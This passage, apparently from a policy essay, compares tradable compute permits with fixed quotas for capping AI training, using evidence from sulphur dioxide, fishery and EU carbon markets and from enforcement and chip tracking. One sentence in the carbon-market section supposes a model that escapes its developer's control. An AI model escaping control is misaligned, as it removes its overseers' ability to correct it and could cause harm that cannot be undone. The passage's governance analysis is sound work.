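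Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, studied the sulphur dioxide market in 2002, when it was fully in operation. They modelled how 761 coal-fired units chose their coal and whether to install scrubbers, then predicted their choices under a uniform standard with the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million, or 20% of compliance costs. They consider this a lower bound, partly because emissions had not yet fallen to the long-run limit and partly because a one-year comparison leaves out the benefit of saving permits for later years. Some companies still missed chances to save money by trading. Fourteen units had installed scrubbers that cost $247 to $1,702 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed, when a permit cost about $160.

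### Health damage from permit trading

For those 761 units, health damage was also about $170 million lower under trading than it would have been under the uniform standard, a difference of only 0.18% of the total damage. But the units were emitting about 40% more than their own permits for the year allowed, mostly because they had bought permits from other units. The uniform standard in this comparison let them emit just as much, so the comparison does not measure the effect of moving permits to them.

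To measure how trading affected health damage, Chan and colleagues compared actual emissions in 2002 with a case in which every unit in the programme emitted only what its own permits allowed, including any saved permits it used that year. Of their comparisons, this one is closest to compute quotas with and without trade, because total emissions are 10.2 million tons in both cases. Trading raised health damage by $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, with an estimated 386 additional deaths. The increase in damage ranges from $0.75 billion to $3.4 billion under other assumptions about the value of a life and the effect of pollution on mortality.

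Generating units west of the Mississippi sold permits to units in the more densely populated east. Eastern units paid more to cut emissions because low-sulphur coal comes mostly from the west, and their pollution reached more people. Geography, without any carelessness by companies, thus produced the positive covariance between private value and harm that can make trading worse than quotas.

Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion of damage from the $200 million of savings and concluding that trading failed, because the savings cover 761 units and the damage covers every unit in the programme. Trading could have saved much more across the whole programme. Their results show that trading can raise harm substantially even when total pollution doesn't change, but they don't settle whether the programme did more good than harm.

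The sulphur market is evidence that companies differ enough for trading to save money, though it took time to work well. It is weak evidence about developers' power to move permit prices, because it had far more participants than a compute market would. It also can't show whether the developers that buy compute permits would be the more dangerous ones.

### Fishing quotas

Fisheries come closest to testing tradability by itself, because some governments first gave boats fixed quotas and later let them trade those quotas. Aspelund (2025), in *Redistribution in Environmental Permit Markets*, studied Iceland, where small boats had non-tradable cod quotas until 2001, then kept the same allocations but could buy and sell the right to use them. Boats with above-median catches per worker per day gained about 15 percentage points in harvest share relative to their allocations.

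Using a model fitted to the behaviour of Iceland's fishing fleet, Aspelund estimates that trading raised the fleet's total profit by 12%, compared with every boat catching exactly its own allocation. The gain in the running example is similar, with private value rising 15%, from 60 to 69, so it is at least plausible. The example's equal starting quotas are less realistic, because Iceland based its allocations on past catches.

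The gains did not reach everyone. Catches shifted to more productive boats that used fewer workers, which reduced the labour needed per tonne by about 12% by 2006. Crews earn a share of their boat's revenue, and the gap between high-paid and low-paid fishery workers widened by about a quarter. The welfare formula for compute leaves out such effects on jobs and pay, although a developer that sold most of its permits would presumably need fewer researchers too.

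Iceland limits trading to protect small boats and their crews. A boat has to use at least half of its annual allocation, and small boats trade mainly in a separate market. The half-use rule reduced the gains from trade by about 15%, and the separate market reduced them by about 5%. The rules helped some of the people they were meant to protect, but each dollar that the half-use rule moved from the richer half of fishery workers to the poorer half cost $6.19 in lost profit.

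A government worried about a few companies dominating AI could require each developer to use at least half of its permits. In the running example, C could then sell only 2 of its 4 permits. A, B and C would train 6.5, 3.5 and 2 units at a permit price of 3.5, and total private value would be 68.25. The rule would reduce the gains from trade only from 9 to 8.25, and C would train twice as much as under free trading. Such rules can reduce value more when users differ widely. Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, estimate that trading restrictions in Alaska cut the value of the halibut fishery to its permit holders by 25% and the value of the sablefish fishery by 9%.

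Norway's coastal cod fishery is relevant to training runs that lose much of their value when they are too small. Under Norway's non-tradable system, an owner with two quotas had to use two vessels. When the government let owners of larger vessels combine quotas on one vessel, those vessels caught 50–86% more and became 25–46% more productive than smaller vessels that still couldn't combine quotas. *Why Is Trading So Important in Cap and Trade?* (Ho, 2023) estimates that the larger scale by itself saved about 1.3–5.5% of a vessel's costs. Better productivity was a main reason medium-sized vessels caught more, and scale was a main reason the largest vessels caught more in the first three years after they acquired extra quotas.

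Some of the gains attributed to trading may come from individual quotas themselves. Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) compared two similar groups of Norwegian fishers under different management and found that individual quotas raised productivity and the prices of some fish, even though the rules allowed very little trading. They suggest that systems with limited trading can achieve much of what economists expect from freely tradable quotas. Individual quotas also remove fishers' reason to race for a shared catch. A cap on compute would similarly slow a race between developers, whether or not they could trade permits.

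Evidence from fisheries strongly supports the premise that trade moves a limited right towards more productive users, but it can't show whether a developer would buy permits to shut out its rivals. Iceland exports almost all its processed fish, and Aspelund assumes that boats can't affect world prices, so a boat gains little by keeping another one in port. Ho also found no change in fish prices after Norwegian vessels combined their quotas. Another difference is that a tonne of the same kind of cod depletes the stock by about the same amount whoever catches it, while the harm from a unit of compute may depend on who uses it.

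### The European carbon market

The European Union's carbon market began in 2005, with most permits given out for free. *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) reports that emissions in the first two years were about 3% below the number of permits. Governments may have issued too many permits, but the surplus could also have come from companies cutting emissions, which they had a reason to do because carbon had a significant price in those years.

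To distinguish an oversupply of permits from real emissions cuts, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated what each country would have emitted without the market in 2005–07. They concluded that governments had issued too many permits in some places and that companies had also cut emissions. The price of a permit still fell from about €30 in April 2006 to almost nothing by late 2007, because companies could not save permits from this trial period for the next one.

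An AI regulator would also need to estimate how much compute developers would use without a cap, which changes much faster than a power station's emissions. An overly generous cap changes the comparison in the running example, because developers sell spare permits but leave spare quota unused. The table compares welfare under the two methods.

| Cap | Equal quota for each developer | Compute used under quotas | Welfare under quotas | Welfare under trading |
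| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 33 |
| 15 | 5 | 14 | 26 | 31.5 |
| 18 | 6 | 16 | 26 | 27 |
| 21 | 7 | 18 | 24 | 19.5 |

At a cap of 21, tradable permits no longer restrain anyone, but equal quotas of 7 still hold A below the 10 units it wants, while C uses only 4 of its 7. A regulator that seriously overestimates how much compute is safe therefore does better with equal quotas in this example. Trading is still better if the error is moderate. The European studies don't compare the market with fixed quotas, so they provide no direct evidence on this.

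Christoph draws an optimistic lesson from the European market, because regulators later tightened the cap and covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47%. This supports the premise that a permit market can recover from a bad start, but it doesn't show how much of the fall the market caused, since governments also subsidised renewable energy and some industries shrank for other reasons.

Recovering from a loose cap may also be harder for AI than for carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide does its damage gradually, so a government can make up for a few years of extra emissions by setting a lower cap later. If a loose cap allowed a developer to train a model that escaped its control, tightening the cap the next year would not undo the harm. The European experience therefore supports starting with a low cap and raising it as evidence comes in, even though a low cap costs developers more at first.

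## Enforcing a quota and enforcing a permit

The lower the cap, the more a developer can gain by breaking it. Under a uniform quota, the gain from one extra unit is the developer's marginal value at the quota. With quotas of 4 units, that is 6 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. Under trading, all three gain the permit price, 3, because a developer that uses a unit of compute without a permit either avoids buying one or has one more to sell.

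A developer that cares only about expected profit breaks the rule if this gain exceeds the *expected fine*, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Deterring everyone therefore takes an expected fine of 6 per unit under quotas, but only 3 under permits. If the actual fine is 12 per unit, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching a violation under quotas and a 25% chance under permits.

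These figures assume that the fine per unit is constant and that inspectors are equally likely to catch any developer, however much it trains. The table shows how much the developers train at different expected fines.

| Expected fine per unit | Quotas: A, B, C | Total | Permits: A, B, C | Total | Permit price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 7, 4, 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 6, 4, 4 | 14 | 7, 4, 1 | 12 | 3 |
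| 2 | 8, 5, 4 | 17 | 8, 5, 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 0 | 10, 7, 4 | 21 | 10, 7, 4 | 21 | 0 |

If the expected fine is 4, developer A exceeds its quota by 2 units, but no developer breaks the permit rule, because a permit costs less than the fine. If the expected fine is 2, no developer will pay more than 2 for a permit, so the permit price falls to 2 and the developers train 3 units more than their permits cover.

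Weak enforcement of a quota can raise or lower welfare. If each unit does harm of 3, welfare is 24 when everyone obeys and 28 when the expected fine is 4, because A's extra units are worth more than the harm they do. But if every unit beyond the twelfth does harm of 10, A's violation cuts welfare from 24 to 14.

Tailored quotas of 7, 4 and 1 need the same expected fine as permits, 3, because all three developers have a marginal value of 3 at those quotas. If the regulator misjudges the developers and assigns 5, 5 and 2, it needs an expected fine of 5 to deter A from exceeding its quota.

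The fine also has to rise with the value of compute. If a better algorithm raises every marginal value by 2, the expected fine has to rise to 8 under equal quotas and 5 under permits. The regulator can see a price only under permits, and can then set the fine as a multiple of it. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine of just over four times the price is enough at any price. Congress set the fine for excess sulphur dioxide at $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, which was far above the usual permit price. Every company complied in the first three years.

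### Which developers to inspect

*Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant* (Malik 1990) shows that a firm that cheats in a permit market still pollutes until its marginal value equals the permit price, provided its chance of an audit is constant or depends only on the size of its violation. Total pollution exceeds the cap, but the market divides it efficiently. In the example, the best division of 15 units is 8, 5 and 2. An AI regulator would probably break this audit condition by auditing the largest developers more often, and the division would then no longer be the best one.

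In *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System* (1999), Stranlund and Dhanda asked how a regulator with a fixed budget should divide its inspections. In their model, the fine for each additional unit rises with the size of the violation. A firm exceeds its permits until the expected fine on the next unit equals the permit price. That price is the same for everyone, so firms that face the same inspections and fines exceed their permits by the same amount, however different their businesses are. If inspections cost the same everywhere, the regulator should therefore inspect all firms equally. Earlier work found that under fixed standards, inspectors should instead concentrate on the firms for which compliance is most expensive.

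The saving from permits depends on how much the regulator knows. With a fine of 12 per unit, a regulator that knew every private value could enforce the equal quotas by inspecting A half of the time, B a quarter of the time and C never. That is 0.75 inspections per period, the same as inspecting all three a quarter of the time under permits. A regulator that doesn't know who is most tempted to exceed their quota has to inspect all three half of the time, or 1.5 inspections per period, which is twice as many as under permits.

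Equal inspection is the best policy only if the permit market is competitive. If A buys fewer permits to hold down the price, its marginal value is 3.75, or 4.75 if it has to buy all its permits at auction. Inspectors should then watch A more closely than the others. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) point out that when one firm has market power, the initial division of permits affects compliance throughout the market.

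Permits can also do worse than quotas if the fine has a different shape. *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement* (Keeler 1990) compared permits with uniform standards, and Keeler later found that permits can lead to more violations. The running example can produce the same result. Suppose the expected fine on the next unit is the square of the excess, so it is almost nothing for a small violation and 4 for an excess of 2 units. Under quotas, A exceeds by 2 units and B by 1.3, for a total of 15.3. Under permits, all three exceed by 1.3, for a total of 15.9, because this fine deters one large violation more than three small ones.

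Tailored quotas may also be cheaper to enforce than permits. Chavez, Villena and Stranlund (2008) compare the two and suggest that ordinary permit trading may not be cost-effective once enforcement costs are included. If A were much harder to inspect than C, a regulator could give A a slightly larger quota to reduce its incentive to exceed it. A permit market gives every developer the same incentive to violate, regardless of inspection costs.

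### Sellers and undeclared compute

A permit scheme needs a registry that records who holds each permit, which should be cheap with only a few developers. If permits carry risk weights, developers will also dispute their scores. The most important extra task is checking sellers. C has no reason to exceed a quota of 4, but under trading it gains 3 from each unit it trains without a permit.

Suppose one developer can train as much as it likes without the regulator finding out. Under quotas, the others still train 4 units each. Under trading, the cheat also sells its 4 permits, and the others use them to train more.

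| Undetected developer | Total under quotas | Total under trading | Welfare under quotas | Welfare under trading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 12 | 24 | 33 |
| A | 18 | 21 | 24 | 19.5 |
| B | 15 | 19 | 19.5 | 24.5 |
| C | 12 | 16 | 24 | 28.25 |

Under trading, one developer's cheating lets the others use more compute too. If A cheats, B and C want only 11 of the 12 permits, so the permits become worthless and the cap no longer restrains anyone. If B or C cheats, welfare is still higher under trading than under quotas, but only because harm in this example stays at 3 per unit. If harm were 10 per unit beyond the twelfth, quotas would do better whichever developer cheated.

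Malik warns that in a small market, one firm's violations can change the permit price and therefore how much every other firm pollutes. A regulator can reduce this risk by comparing each seller's permits with its chips, electricity use and published models. If a developer sells all its permits and then releases a much stronger model, the regulator has reason to ask how it trained the model.

### What regulators can measure

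Under either instrument, the regulator needs to know each developer's total training compute, across all its sites, for the whole period. At present it would have to rely on developers' own reports for much of this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed policy in the European Union, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical check on the compute developers report. Self-reporting can still help, as Stranlund and Chavez, in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, find that requiring firms to report their own emissions can reduce monitoring costs.

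Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling compute by how ready they are. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records and send inspectors to data centres. In tests, software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers that try to disguise their training. Electricity meters can reveal heavy computing but not whether it is training or inference, which is a serious gap if the cap covers only training.

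The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the company designed the counters for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that secure chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A cap that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on records, inspections and staff.

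*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six largely independent ways to do both. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies) and need relatively little preparation. The other three use security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. Determined states could probably get round these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

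Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as evidence of how its chips are used. The think tank IFP wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data centre and fund research into verification.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and they expect that much of the rest is traceable too. They think regulators could track new chips and control known ones, by shutting them down if necessary. Finding undeclared sites is the hardest part of enforcement, and it gets harder as better algorithms make smaller sites dangerous. This counts against trading, because a lab that trains undetected can sell its permits for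 others to use, so its cheating adds more to total training than it would under a quota.

The United States may soon require some chip tracking. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some mechanism to detect such smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, but never in writing, that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional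 leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

The bill would only partly help enforce a cap. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. The bill mainly covers location, whereas a cap on training depends on use. It also lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and one option is periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. The fines in the running example depend on this too, because a developer that knows when inspectors are coming is much less likely to be caught.

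A full enforcement system would burden the industry, and most of that burden would be the same under quotas and permits. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and data centres to publish the size of their training runs. Astral Codex Ten compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines, and guesses that it would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance.

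### Training in countries without a cap

A developer can also avoid a cap legally by training in a country that doesn't have one. If training abroad costs 4 more per unit, the extra cost has the same effect as an expected fine of 4. Under quotas, A trains 2 units abroad, while under permits nobody does, because a permit costs less than the extra 4.

When deciding whether to move the whole company, a developer instead compares its total value at home with its value without a cap. The table shows what each developer would gain by leaving if it gave up its free permits, before subtracting the cost of the move.

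| Rule at home | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal quotas | 18 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Equal free permits, then trade | 13.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Auction | 25.5 | 16.5 | 7.5 |

Bornstein and Bedi call this kind of relocation "AI leakage" and recommend free permits to prevent it. The table supports this recommendation only if a developer loses its permits when it leaves. If it could keep its permits and sell them at 3 each, it would gain as much by leaving as it would under an auction.

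The regulator also has to cancel a departing developer's permits. If A leaves and all 12 permits remain, B uses 7 units and C uses 4, and the three developers use 21 units worldwide, the same as without a cap. If the regulator cancels A's 4 permits, B and C use a total of 8 units and the worldwide total is 18, the same as under quotas.

Governments can make relocation harder by regulating companies by where they are based. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a US rule that took effect in November 2026 and requires licences for certain shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. A cap could likewise cover an American developer wherever it trains its models. The developer could still move its headquarters, and its foreign rivals would remain outside the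 cap.

Only an agreement among the main AI powers would cover those rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips and checking their use. If the two countries adopted separate caps with separate permits, developers would have a reason to move training to the country with cheaper permits. Permits valid in both countries would remove that reason, but each government would depend on the other's inspectors to keep the total under the cap.
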